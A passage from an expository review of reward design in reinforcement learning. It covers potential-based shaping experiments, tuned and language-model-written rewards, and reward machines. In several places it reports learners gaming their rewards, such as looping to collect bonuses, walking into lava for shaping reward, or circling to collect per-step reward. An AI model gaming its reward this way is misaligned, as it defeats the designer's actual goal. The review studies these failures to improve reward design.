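The theorem is about which policy is best, but a learner may take a very long time to find that policy or never find it. Even a potential that contains no information about the route can greatly affect learning. Suppose Φ is 10 in every cell of the corridor except the goal, where it is 0. Each ordinary step then earns 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, the same as under the step charge, so a learner that starts with estimates of zero and always takes the action with the highest estimate will again try everything.

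Now suppose Φ is −10 in every cell except the goal. Each ordinary step earns +1, so the value of the first action the learner tries in a cell rises above zero and stays above that of the untried action. The learner then repeats its first choice in that cell forever. If it breaks ties by tossing a coin, it reaches the goal only if all five first choices are "right", a chance of 1 in 32. The best policy is the same in all three cases, but under the plain goal reward the same learner would reach the goal in 30 steps on average.

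Wiewiora similarly warned, based on Koenig and Simmons's work on exploration, that a badly chosen potential can make learning time grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Even with a perfect potential, learning speed depends on the learner's starting estimates. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) set Φ to V* in a 25-by-25 grid, which makes the best actions worth zero and all others less. If the learner's estimates start at zero, trying a best action doesn't change that action's estimate. If they start slightly below zero, the best action's estimate rises at the first try and stands out.

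The value of the guarantee also depends on the task reward. If the designer forgot to include speed or safety in it, shaping preserves the omission.

### An experiment with walls and lava

In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) measured how much the choice of potential matters in practice, using two navigation tasks on a 9-by-9 grid. The start and the goal are in opposite corners, and a barrier with a single gap crosses the grid. The barrier is a wall in one task and lava in the other, and stepping into the lava ends the episode with a reward of 0. Reaching the goal gives a reward between 0.1 and 1, depending on how quickly the learner gets there. Each episode has a new map and lasts at most 324 steps.

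The learner used PPO, a common algorithm that adjusts a policy directly in small steps. It had no memory and saw only the 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 area around it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar kept everything else the same and changed only the reward:

- The baseline was the task reward alone.
- The straight-line potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, ignoring walls and lava.
- The shortest-path potential was minus the length of the shortest route around walls and lava.
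- A non-potential bonus rewarded any reduction in straight-line distance and did not charge for moving away, like the reward that sent the bicycle round in circles.

They scaled both distances so that the potential at the start was −1. Two further versions adjusted the potentials to test particular explanations. They ran each combination of reward, task and view ten times, for three million steps each time and a total of 160 runs. Khabibullaev and Dandekar registered their comparisons and statistical tests before running the experiments, except for one follow-up. The table gives the average success rate over all of training, where 1 means success in every test from the start.

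| Reward | Lava, 7×7 view | Lava, 5×5 view | Wall, 7×7 view | Wall, 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Non-potential bonus | 0.00 | Not tested | 0.00 | Not tested |

In the lava task, the shortest-path potential clearly beat the straight-line one with both views. It also beat the baseline, though with the larger view the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.0499). The straight-line potential made no detectable difference. The baseline mainly struggled to find the gap in the lava. In five of its runs with the larger view, 88 percent of the episodes that ran out of time ended before the learner had crossed the lava line. The shortest-path potential leads the learner through the gap, while the straight-line potential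 can lead it to the edge of the lava.

None of the 20 runs with the non-potential bonus learned either task. The trained policies looped in almost every episode. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions because the learner has to turn around twice. Repeating this forever is worth up to about 2.0, which is of the same order as reaching the goal. The straight-line potential used the same distances but penalised moving away, and most of its runs learned.

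Both potentials led to more deaths early in training. Over the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 22.5 percent of episodes ended in lava under the baseline, 28.9 percent under the shortest-path potential and 53.3 percent under the straight-line potential. With the smaller view, the figures were 18.7, 43.0 and 58.2 percent. Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted that the cause would be the rule that potentials must be zero where an episode ends. Their potentials were negative everywhere else, so any step that ended the episode, even into lava, brought a bonus. Halfway to the goal, under the straight-line potential, stepping into lava gave about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gave at most 0.12.

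This does not contradict the theorem. The discounted shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the learner dies or reaches the goal, so the task reward still makes reaching the goal better. But a learner that has rarely reached the goal has little evidence that it is better. The designer also cannot lower the potential of the lava itself, because it must be zero. Khabibullaev and Dandekar instead lowered the potential of the cells beside the lava, but this neither raised the success rate nor reduced the number of deaths.

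The baseline already did well in the wall task, so shaping could mostly only do harm. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential significantly slowed learning, and three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned, going in loops until time ran out. A negative potential gives a small reward for every step spent away from the goal, and the failed runs collected more undiscounted reward in episodes that ran out of time (2.51 to 2.77) than in episodes that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14). To test whether this was the cause, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential, so that standing still was penalised. Two of ten runs still failed. They suggest that PPO's value estimator may be unable to learn the effect of a potential that depends on parts of the map it cannot see, but they did not test this.

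The experiment also tested whether shaping helps more when the learner sees less, and found no detectable difference. It shows that rewards with the same best policy can produce very different learners, but with only two small tasks, one set of PPO settings and ten runs per condition, it cannot show how common any of these failures are.

### How much a potential can contain

The shortest-path potential worked best in the lava task because it contained the most information. A program computed it by searching the whole map, which the learner could not see, and finding the length of the shortest route from every cell to the goal. The program had therefore solved each maze before the learner started. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not test how much of the benefit came from this extra information and how much from delivering it as a reward.

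Potentials have contained much of the solution from the beginning. According to Klassen's slides, the 1999 experiments included a grid in which a move went as intended 80 percent of the time and otherwise in a random direction. The potential was minus the number of moves to the goal divided by 0.8, which is a fair estimate of V*. In another grid, the learner had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential depended on how many it had collected, so the designer had already divided the task into stages. Ng and colleagues' results suggest finding a good potential by approximating V*. If the potential is V* itself, the learner only has to consider the next reward.

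The theorem holds for all of these potentials, whether a person, a search program or a language model supplied them. It also holds for a potential that is the same in every state. This is a problem for anyone who uses an unchanged best policy as the test of acceptable guidance, because the test protects the goal but doesn't limit how much of the solution the designer provides. In the corridor, a bonus of 0.3 for each step right and a potential that rises by 0.3 per cell both express the advice "go right", but only the potential passes the test.

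## The view that reward is a setting to be judged by results

Sutton and Barto's rule and the test of an unchanged best policy are both ways to judge a reward by what it contains. Another view is that designers should judge a reward by the results of training a learner on it. The reward is then an adjustable setting of the learning system, like the learning rate, and the best reward is whichever produces the best behaviour by the designer's own measure.

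Sutton and Barto describe this approach in Section 17.4 of their textbook. They observe that designers often find a reward by informal trial and error. If the learner fails, learns too slowly or learns the wrong thing, the designer changes the reward and tries again. A program can automate this search by training a learner on each of many candidate rewards and scoring the results with a "high-level" objective that encodes the designer's true goal.

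They add that the learner's goal should not always be the same as the designer's, which is surprising after their advice on chess. A learner has limited computing power, information and time, and it may get closer to the designer's goal by pursuing a different one. In their example, people cannot directly sense the nutritional value of most foods, so evolution gave them a liking for certain tastes. In the same section, they still warn against adding rewards for subgoals that merely seem important. The two pieces of advice are compatible if what matters is whether anyone has checked the reward against the true goal.

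### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave this view a precise form. They start with a particular learner, a set of candidate rewards, a range of environments and a fitness function F, which scores everything the learner does during its lifetime. The optimal reward r* is the candidate with the highest average fitness:

r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

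Here h is the history that the learner produces when it learns from r in a randomly chosen environment, and E is the average over environments and chance events. The learner adjusts its policy to get more reward from r and has no access to F. An outer search compares candidate reward functions using only F.

In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, a learner moves around a grid of 36 cells with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and after drinking it becomes thirsty again with a probability of 0.1 per step. Its fitness increases by one with each meal but does not increase when it drinks. Over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, the researchers tested 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hunger and thirst.

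The best reward gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being only hungry, 1 for being only thirsty and 0.5 for being neither. Every reward that beat the best one based on hunger alone also penalised thirst in a hungry learner. The size of this penalty mattered, and 0.04 gave the best results. Some other rewards made quenching thirst so attractive that the learner ate too rarely. The search had therefore found part of the solution, that water matters, and built it into the reward.

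In another experiment, the food came in boxes, but the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps. The best reward function gave a hungry learner slightly more reward for a half-open box than for a closed one. This led the learner to practise opening boxes, so it was ready when the food arrived.

### A bird with limited foresight

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, studied why a different goal can help. Their learner is a simulated bird in a 3-by-3 grid of three dead-end corridors. One worm is at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible, so the designer's reward is 1 per worm.

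The bird learns what its actions do and plans a fixed number of steps ahead. In the worst case it has to look 8 steps ahead to foresee the reward for eating. A bird that looks only 3 steps ahead often finds that every plan is worth zero, and it then moves at random.

Sorg and colleagues let the outer search choose the weights in a reward with two terms:

β_E × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β_c × (1 − 1/c)

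Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. The second term is 0 for an action it took on the previous step, half of β_c for one it took two steps ago and 95 percent of β_c for one it took 20 steps ago. The term encourages the bird to try actions it has not taken recently, but contains no information about worms. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that Sutton and Barto use a similar bonus in one of their own learners.

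The search tuned the weights separately for planning depths from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the bird does not plan, so no reward can help it. From depth 8 up, the bird can foresee every worm, and the designer's reward is already the best. At the depths in between, the tuned reward helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as two more steps of planning.

A second version of the experiment removed the limit on planning but hid the worm until the bird was in the same cell. Over 200,000 steps, a bird that moved at random ate about 1,200 worms, while one with the designer's reward ate fewer than two on average, probably because its model of the world led it back to where it had found its first worm. The next worm was in another corridor, where it would stay until the bird ate it.

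The bird's only job was to eat worms, but the best weights found by tuning were 0.147 for eating and 0.989, nearly seven times as much, for doing something it had not done recently. With this tuned reward, the bird ate about 14,900 worms. A bird that could also remember where it had already looked ate about 23,100.

This bird does best if it never stops exploring, whereas a learner with potential-based shaping is meant to settle on the best policy sooner.

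Sorg and colleagues conjecture that a learner without limits would never need a reward that differs from the designer's. In the corridor, for example, the rightward bonus helps a planner that looks two steps ahead, because its search doesn't reach the goal from cells 0 to 2, but a planner that looks five steps ahead doesn't need the bonus.

Trying every candidate over whole lifetimes takes a lot of computation. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method that instead improves the reward gradually while the learner is running.

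### Language models as reward designers

People had chosen the formula, and these searches adjusted a few numbers in it. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) argues that reinforcement learning will not work in the real world if every new environment first needs a reward function. Language models can write both the formula and its numbers.

Eureka (2023) established the method. A language model writes reward functions as program code, and a simulator trains learners on many of them in parallel. The system scores the trained learners, and the model revises the more successful rewards for the next round. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an evolutionary search over hundreds of candidates, and examines why such rewards fail and whether a few targeted revisions could replace a broad search.

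Their language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote extra rewards for learners in small grid worlds. In the version with revisions, the learner first trained for 500 episodes. A program then checked for warning signs, such as high reward with little success, and the language model rewrote the reward up to three times. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes at the end of training, averaged over ten runs.

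| Task | Task reward only | First draft | Revised | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (fetch a key, open a door, reach a goal) | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor (find a key along a corridor) | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| LavaGap (cross a gap in lava) | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms (find a goal in connected rooms) | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

The extra rewards helped most in tasks with clear stages and hurt performance in LavaGap and FourRooms, where the learner mainly had to find its way. First drafts varied greatly in quality. When Wang and colleagues trained learners on five DoorKey rewards with five random starting conditions each, the choice of reward accounted for about 96 percent of the variation in success. One draft gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, so the learner walked in circles collecting it and completed the task only about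 5 percent of the time.

Much of the improvement came from general advice in the prompt. When the language model received only the scores and a request to do better, success in KeyCorridor fell from 86.7 to 11.5 percent. Adding a fixed list of common mistakes, without a diagnosis of the run, brought it back to 70.7 percent. People had written that list, so part of the designer's work had moved from writing the reward to writing the prompt.

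Wang and colleagues then gave the models the same advice and a complete description of the environment for their first drafts. Across three language models and two tasks, revision no longer produced a statistically reliable gain in any of the six combinations. The average for Claude Opus 5 in KeyCorridor rose from 84.2 to 99.9 percent, but the average for Haiku fell from 52.1 to 46.5 percent. DeepSeek V4 Pro's first drafts for DoorKey already reached 99.5 percent, which left almost no room for improvement.

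The method also depends on a suitable measure of success. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward, and the task has no defined point of success. The checking program therefore recorded a success rate of zero and warned of reward hacking after every round. In response, the language model removed useful parts of the reward. After the same total training, the robot's average return was 525 with the revised rewards and 882 with the ordinary one.

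### Limiting the model to a potential

A language model can also supply a potential instead of a complete reward, so that its mistakes cannot change which policy is best. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) show a model pairs of images and ask which is closer to the goal. They fit a score to its answers and use that score as the potential. Because wrong answers should only reduce the benefit, the method can use a small, cheap model. It sped up learning in simulated robot tasks such as opening a drawer.

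They also keep the potential below 0.9 when the reward for reaching the goal is 1, so a learner still gets a positive reward when it enters the goal.

In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) have a language model divide a task into subgoals and score the learner's progress towards the current one. They argue that the usual guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged covers these scores. In a three-state example, the best policy stayed the same under four different potentials, including one many times larger than the task's own rewards.

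However, the guarantee fails when the subgoal changes. Their formula scores the new state against the old subgoal on arrival, but against the new subgoal when the next step begins. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a state scores 1 on the subgoal just completed and 0 on the next. The learner gains 0.9 on entering that state and loses nothing on leaving it. This breaks Devlin and Kudenko's rule that a state's score must be the same on arrival and departure, and it gives the learner a bonus for completing whatever subgoals the language model chose. Scoring the state against the new subgoal both times would solve the problem, provided the potential is also zero wherever an episode ends.

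### Writing the reward or writing the policy

A language model that can write a reward may also be able to write the policy. In systems such as Code as Policies, the model writes the program that controls the robot. Such a program needs no training, people can read it, and there is no learner to exploit a gap between the reward and the intended behaviour. But writing the policy requires knowledge of how to act, not only of how to recognise progress. As Hounwanou and colleagues point out, a language model lacks knowledge of how many small movements it takes to cross a hallway, and it cannot recover from a failed grasp. With a reward, the learner can work out these details by practice, but each candidate reward needs its own training run.

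The choice therefore depends on how much of the problem the reward leaves unsolved. A DoorKey reward for picking up the key, opening the door and reaching the goal in turn already lists the stages, and an ordinary search and path-finding program could do most of the rest. For a robot arm, a list of stages leaves out the motor commands, which are often the harder part.

Klissarov and colleagues (2025) made a related comparison that included reward code and asking a language model directly for rewards or actions. According to Müller and Kudenko, reward code matched the task better than rewards based on the similarity between a state and a description of the goal, but it needed a useful symbolic description of the environment. Language models were also unreliable at predicting how an environment would respond, which would make it harder for them to write a policy too. Learning a reward from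 the model's preferences worked best, although it sometimes encouraged unwanted behaviour.

### Rewards that suit only one learner

If the best reward depends on the learner's limits, a reward tuned for one learner may fail with another. The tuned reward depends on the tuner's choices of algorithm, settings and simulator, even though none of these appear in its formula. Booth and colleagues, who studied how serious this problem is, surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 22 had used trial and error to refine their most recent reward.

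They tested 5,196 rewards in a version of the hungry-and-thirsty world with 200-step episodes. They ranked the rewards by how often the learner was fed during training, then changed the discount factor, γ, and ranked them again. The rankings for γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. If one reward did better than another at γ = 0.99, it also did better at γ = 0.8 only about 54 percent of the time. Each ranking used averages of ten runs, so chance must account for some of the disagreement.

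The largest differences held up over 1,000 further runs, though. With a reward of 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise, the learner was fed on about 12,600 steps at γ = 0.99 and about 94,300 at γ = 0.8. Changing the learning algorithm had similar effects. This sensitivity makes it hard to compare algorithms fairly, because a researcher may have tuned the reward to suit one of them.

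Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with expertise in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for this world. A reward for being fed would have been enough for any of the available algorithms, but 97 percent of participants added something to it. Of the 22 participants whose rewards were tested for overfitting, 15 had rejected a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant's rejected reward kept the learner fed on about 138,000 steps, compared with about 1,000 for the reward they submitted.

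Many of the rewards also misstated the task. Most participants rated how good each situation was without considering how the rewards would add up. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking, even though the ranking looks reasonable.

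A reward tuned for one world sometimes works in another. Sorg and colleagues tuned one reward for a world with a dark room where the bird could not tell its position, and another for a world with a strong fan. Each reward encouraged the bird to avoid places it could not model well. In the windy world, the bird got 0.078 worms per step with the reward tuned for the dark room, close to the 0.081 it got with the reward tuned for the wind and well above the 0.034 it got with the designer's reward. But the learner was the same in both worlds, whereas Booth and colleagues changed it.

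Supporters of this view can accept that tuned rewards may not transfer, because an optimal reward is defined for a particular learner and range of environments. The outer measure stays the same and still states only the goal. Singh and colleagues' fitness function, for example, counts meals and has no term for water. A designer who changes the algorithm can keep this measure and run the search again. Booth and colleagues similarly recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the true problem and once as a setting that helps the algorithm learn. The outer measure can also reveal a bad reward, as the low success rate did for the DoorKey learner that walked in circles.

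This protection covers only the situations the designer tests. In Booth and colleagues' study, 83 percent of the submitted rewards specified the task correctly when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47 percent did when they were in opposite corners. A search that tested only neighbouring corners could have accepted rewards that fail in opposite ones. The search also needs a measure that a program can calculate, which Booth and colleagues acknowledge is hard to define for many tasks.

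The choice of candidate rewards can also reflect what the designer knows about the solution. Sorg and colleagues included the term for neglected actions because they expected it to help a short-sighted planner. Singh and colleagues let the reward depend on thirst. If it could have depended only on hunger, the search could not have put the value of water into the reward, however many candidates it tried.

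## The view that a reward can be a formal specification of stages and order

Fetching coffee and taking it to an office is a task with two stages, and any description of it has to include both. Some researchers conclude that the reward should specify such stages. In their view, a designer who writes "first the coffee, then the office" is describing the task, and the learner still has to work out how to do it.

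### What a reward for single steps cannot say

An ordinary reward, called a *Markov* reward, depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, so it can't reflect earlier steps unless the state records them. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a grid in which the learner sees only its own position. In one successful attempt, the learner steps left onto the coffee machine, steps back, and goes down twice into the office, which earns 1. A learner that skips the coffee and goes straight down twice should earn nothing, but its last step is the same, so a Markov reward has to give that step the same value in both cases.

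The designer could fix this by adding "carrying coffee" to the state. What a Markov reward can express therefore depends on what the state records. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied the limits when the state is fixed. They define a task in three ways:

- A *set of acceptable policies*. A reward expresses the task if all acceptable policies have the same return from the starting state and every other policy has a lower one.
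- An *ordering of policies* from better to worse, which may leave some pairs unranked. The returns from the starting state must follow the ordering.
- An *ordering of trajectories*, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. A designer could use one to say "reach the goal safely within 30 steps, or at least the subgoal within 20".

For each definition, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. For example, suppose the corridor is a ring, with cell 5 next to cell 0, and has no goal. The designer wants the learner to keep going round in one direction but doesn't mind which, so the acceptable policies are "always left" and "always right".

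Suppose some reward makes both of them best from cell 0. "Always right" passes through every cell, so it must also be best from every cell. Otherwise the learner could walk right as far as some cell, switch to something better there, and get a higher return from cell 0. The same is true of "always left". In every cell, then, both actions satisfy

r + γV*(next cell) = V*(this cell)

where r is the reward for that action. Now take any policy that goes left in some cells and right in others, and apply the equation at each of its first T steps:

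V*(0) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ^(T−1)r_T + γ^T V*(cell after T steps)

The last term shrinks to zero as T grows, so this policy also earns V*(0), the highest possible return. One such policy goes right in cells 0 to 2 and left in cells 3 to 5, so it ends up stepping back and forth between cells 2 and 3, which the designer didn't want. No Markov reward can therefore express "keep to one direction" here. In a blog post about the paper, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) give a similar example of a robot that must go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise.

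The designer could solve this problem by recording the direction of the last step in the state and subtracting 1 from the reward for every reversal. Another option is to favour "always right" by penalising every step left, but this rules out "always left", which the designer would also have accepted.

Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable Markov reward, and this happened more often when the policies in a set differed more from each other.

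In another experiment, the researchers listed two very cautious policies for a grid with a fire in it. The algorithm produced a reward from this list, and a learner trained on that reward quickly learned one of the policies. The researchers had expected fast learning because the list contained so much knowledge. A designer who defines a task by its acceptable policies must already know those policies, so a formal specification can contain the entire solution.

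### Reward machines

A *reward machine* supplies the missing memory without listing policies. Toro Icarte and three co-workers proposed the idea in 2018, and *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) developed it further. The machine has a finite number of internal states, which can be thought of as stages of the task. Detectors report events such as "at the coffee machine". For each stage and event, the machine specifies the next stage and a reward.

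In their version of the coffee task, the learner must also avoid breaking decorations by stepping on them. The machine fits in a small table.

| Current stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Reaches the coffee machine | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee | Steps on a decoration | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | Reaches the office | End | 1 |
| Has coffee | Steps on a decoration | End | 0 |
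| Either | Anything else | Same stage | 0 |

The learner chooses its actions based on both its cell and the current stage. Given this pair, the reward is Markov again, so standard learning methods work. A designer can specify a stage without rewarding it. Here the machine gives no reward for picking up the coffee, and its reward is as sparse as the corridor's goal reward.

The stages can still help because the learner has access to the reward machine. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that somebody has to program the reward anyway, so there is little reason to hide the program from the learner.

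Suppose the learner walks into the office without coffee. It stays in the "no coffee" stage and gets a reward of 0. But the machine also specifies that the same step with coffee would have earned 1 and ended the task, and the learner can learn from both experiences. If it uses Q-learning, starts its estimates at 0 and moves them halfway towards each target, its estimate for entering the office with coffee rises to 0.5. It has therefore learned something about the way to the office before it finds any coffee.

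Toro Icarte and colleagues call this method *counterfactual experiences for reward machines*, or CRM. After every real step, it generates one experience for each stage. This takes more computation but no extra steps in the world, and Q-learning with a table of estimates still converges to the best policy. The method assumes the stage does not affect how the world responds to an action. If carrying coffee slowed the learner down, the generated experiences would be wrong.

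One test of the method used Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot with six controllable joints. The task was to run back and forth between two points, with a reward of 1,000 per lap, a small penalty for using force and a limit of 1,000 steps. An ordinary learning algorithm that was given the current stage but not the reward machine did no better than random after 30 million steps. With CRM, the same algorithm averaged 9 laps by the end of training.

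A second method split the task into stages and trained a separate policy to reach each one as fast as possible. Its robot completed about 6 laps. It ran at full speed to each point and overshot, while the CRM robot learned to slow down before turning. In the coffee task, this method can send the learner to the nearest coffee machine even when another would make the whole trip shorter. So the same task description can lead to different behaviour, depending on whether the learner treats the stages as memory or as separate goals.

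Toro Icarte and colleagues also derive a potential from the machine. They calculate a value for each stage as if every event took a single step, then use minus that value as the potential. With γ = 0.9, the coffee task gets potentials of −0.9 before the coffee, −1 after it and 0 at the end. Breaking a decoration then brings an immediate shaping reward of 0.9 or 1, just as stepping into lava did in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiment. The best policy stays the same, but the shaping can mislead the agent early in training. This shaping helped CRM and plain Q-learning in grid worlds but did not help in continuous tasks.

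### Temporal logic and restraining bolts

Designers can also write the task as a formula and have a program turn it into a reward machine. *Linear temporal logic* adds words such as "eventually" and "always" to ordinary logic. The coffee task becomes "eventually coffee and, after that, eventually the office; and always no broken decorations". Toro Icarte and colleagues explain that programs can translate several such languages into reward machines, so one learning method can work with all of them.

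*Restraining bolts for Reinforcement Learning agents* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2020) uses formulas to add rules to a learner that already has a task. The name comes from the devices that restrict droids in Star Wars. An outside authority writes the rules, and a program turns each rule into an automaton that gives extra reward when the learner's behaviour satisfies the rule. The learner also receives the automaton's current state, so it can act differently at different stages.

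In one example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party, and the rule is to give each person exactly one of each and no alcohol to minors. The robot has no information about anyone's age, but the bolt has its own sensors for that, and the robot only has to learn how its rewards depend on the number the bolt sends it. But the bolt works by adding reward, so a robot that earned more by breaking the rule would still learn to break it.

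A formal language makes a specification precise but not necessarily complete. If the designer forgets to mention the decorations, an agent following the best policy may walk through them. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that reward machines do not generally solve this problem.

### Required order and convenient order

De Giacomo and colleagues also applied a bolt to Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. The rule was to clear the columns of bricks from left to right. Two learners, one of which could also shoot at the bricks, learned to follow it. Nothing in the game requires this order. It is part of the goal if someone wants to see the bricks disappear from left to right, but it is advice if the designer merely thinks that it makes the game easier. The formula is the same in both cases, as with the penalty for jerky movement in Sutton and Barto's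 robot arm. The same question arises when designers reward the steps of a language model's reasoning.

To tell whether the order is part of the task, one can ask whether the person who set the task would object if the learner got the same result in another order. A guard who must patrol four rooms in turn has not done the job if he visits them at random. But someone who wants a bridge is unlikely to care whether the builder collected the wood or the iron first.

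The world can also impose an order that the person doesn't care about. In a grid world inspired by the game Minecraft, a learner can make an iron bridge only by taking wood and iron to a factory. The reward doesn't need to specify that the materials come first, because a learner that reaches the factory without them can't make the bridge. A reward that does specify this order contains part of the solution, though it doesn't rule out any way of making an iron bridge.

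Requiring an order that is merely convenient, by contrast, can exclude good solutions. Earlier researchers had described ten tasks in this world as fixed sequences of subgoals. When Toro Icarte and colleagues turned the tasks into reward machines, they removed unnecessary ordering from six, for example by letting the learner collect iron and wood in either order.

Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, measured how much a learner loses under such restrictions. In their version of the world, a learner can also make a rope bridge by taking wood and grass to a toolshed. A planning program can produce a single sequence, such as "wood, grass, toolshed", or a *partial-order plan*, which fixes the order of steps only where it matters. Their method instead finds every partial-order plan for the task and builds one machine that accepts them all.

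They proved that the best policy under the machine that accepts all plans is at least as good as the best policy under a machine made from any single plan. Any behaviour that completes a single plan also completes the machine that accepts them all, so the learner keeps the options it had and gains others.

The experiments used ten maps of 41 by 41 cells for each of three tasks, and each learner trained for 10 million steps. In one task, the learner could collect either gold or a gem, and gold required a bridge. From one starting point, the learner with the permissive machine collected the gem and finished in 60 steps. A learner whose machine prescribed gold by way of a rope bridge took 63 steps. A third learner, whose machine prescribed an iron bridge, could not complete the task after 10 million training steps.

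Learners that used the permissive machine took longer to settle on a policy in all three tasks. A designer who knows a good order can therefore shorten training by specifying it, but risks a worse final policy.

"All plans" also means only those that the designer's description of the world allows. If the description left out grass, the machine would not include the rope bridge, and the proof would not help. Varricchione and colleagues call a description *adequate* if some plan in it matches the steps of a truly best policy. The description of the corridor with an unknown door is not adequate, because it leaves out the door.

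### When a machine becomes a plan

With enough stages, a reward machine can specify the whole route. Suppose the designer of the corridor writes a machine with five stages, which require the learner to reach cells 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in turn, and gives a reward of 1 for completing the last. A learner that takes the door in cell 1 reaches the goal before the machine has passed the stage for cell 2, so it gets no reward. The midpoint and rightward bonuses only made the door less attractive than the long walk, but this machine rules it out. If the designer also adds a reward for each stage, the machine becomes a list of directions with a reward for following each one, and the learner no longer has to look ahead.

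The number of stages is still a poor measure of how much of the solution a machine contains. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a machine with a single stage can express any Markov reward, which includes the corridor's matching reward that specifies every move. One of their Half-Cheetah tasks used a chain of stages for five points along a track, with the large reward only at the last. The robot had to pass the first four points anyway, so these stages ruled out no way of reaching the last one, and the machine did not specify how to move the joints.

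In that task, the method that trains a separate policy for each stage did best, reaching the end in under 90 steps. CRM was unreliable and took 120 steps in some runs. Simulating experience in other stages gave the learner little new information, because only the last point brought the large reward. The intermediate points helped when reaching each one brought a reward.

An automaton can even control a robot without any learning. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Yang and colleagues in which a language model writes an automaton from instructions and the automaton then directs the robot. This is possible when the robot can already carry out each stage; otherwise, it still has to learn the movements.

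A finite machine can count to a fixed number by using a separate stage for each count, but it cannot require a learner to deliver as many coffees as letters when neither number has an upper limit.

### Machines from language models

Writing a reward machine by hand takes expertise, so researchers have begun to use language models. In *ARM-FM* (2025), Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues had GPT-4o write the stages, the rewards, the code that detects events and a short instruction for each stage. The learner receives a numerical representation of the current instruction. Similar instructions have similar representations, so the learner can reuse what it learned about picking up a red key when it has to pick up a blue one.

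One task was to mine a diamond in a three-dimensional world like Minecraft's, and the task reward was given only for the diamond. The language model wrote a machine that rewarded collecting wood, stone, iron and diamond in that order. The standard algorithm PPO made almost no progress with the task reward alone, but with the machine it consistently completed the whole sequence.

Here the user asked for a diamond, and the language model turned the specification into a plan by filling in the recipe from its knowledge of such games. The game requires these materials in this order, so the recipe did not exclude a better one. But besides describing what the user wanted, the model solved part of the problem by finding the right sequence.

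People still corrected several of the machines. For KeyCorridor, the task of finding a key and opening the right door, the first machine gave too few rewards, and a person suggested rewarding the learner for crossing doors or entering new rooms. In another task, the language model's design did not account for the learner dropping a key after picking it up. In simulated robot tasks, the robot learned from the rewards to grasp an object but not to move it to its destination, so a person adjusted the sizes of the rewards.

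Creus Castanyer and colleagues argue that such rewards preserve the best policy under two conditions. The first is that no loop of stages gives a positive total reward. In one machine, for example, picking up a key adds 0.1 and losing it subtracts 0.1, so the loop totals zero. The second is that the final reward exceeds everything a learner can collect without finishing. These conditions discourage endless loops, but they don't guarantee that the best policy is preserved when later rewards count for less. The corridor's midpoint bonus satisfies both conditions, yet makes the long walk better than the door.

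Parac, Ardon and colleagues tested how accurately a language model can translate instructions into machines. They used Gemma-4-31B, a model that handles both text and images, on 12 tasks such as "open both the drawer and the window". In 114 of 120 attempts, its machine was equivalent to one written by an expert. The other six machines were malformed.

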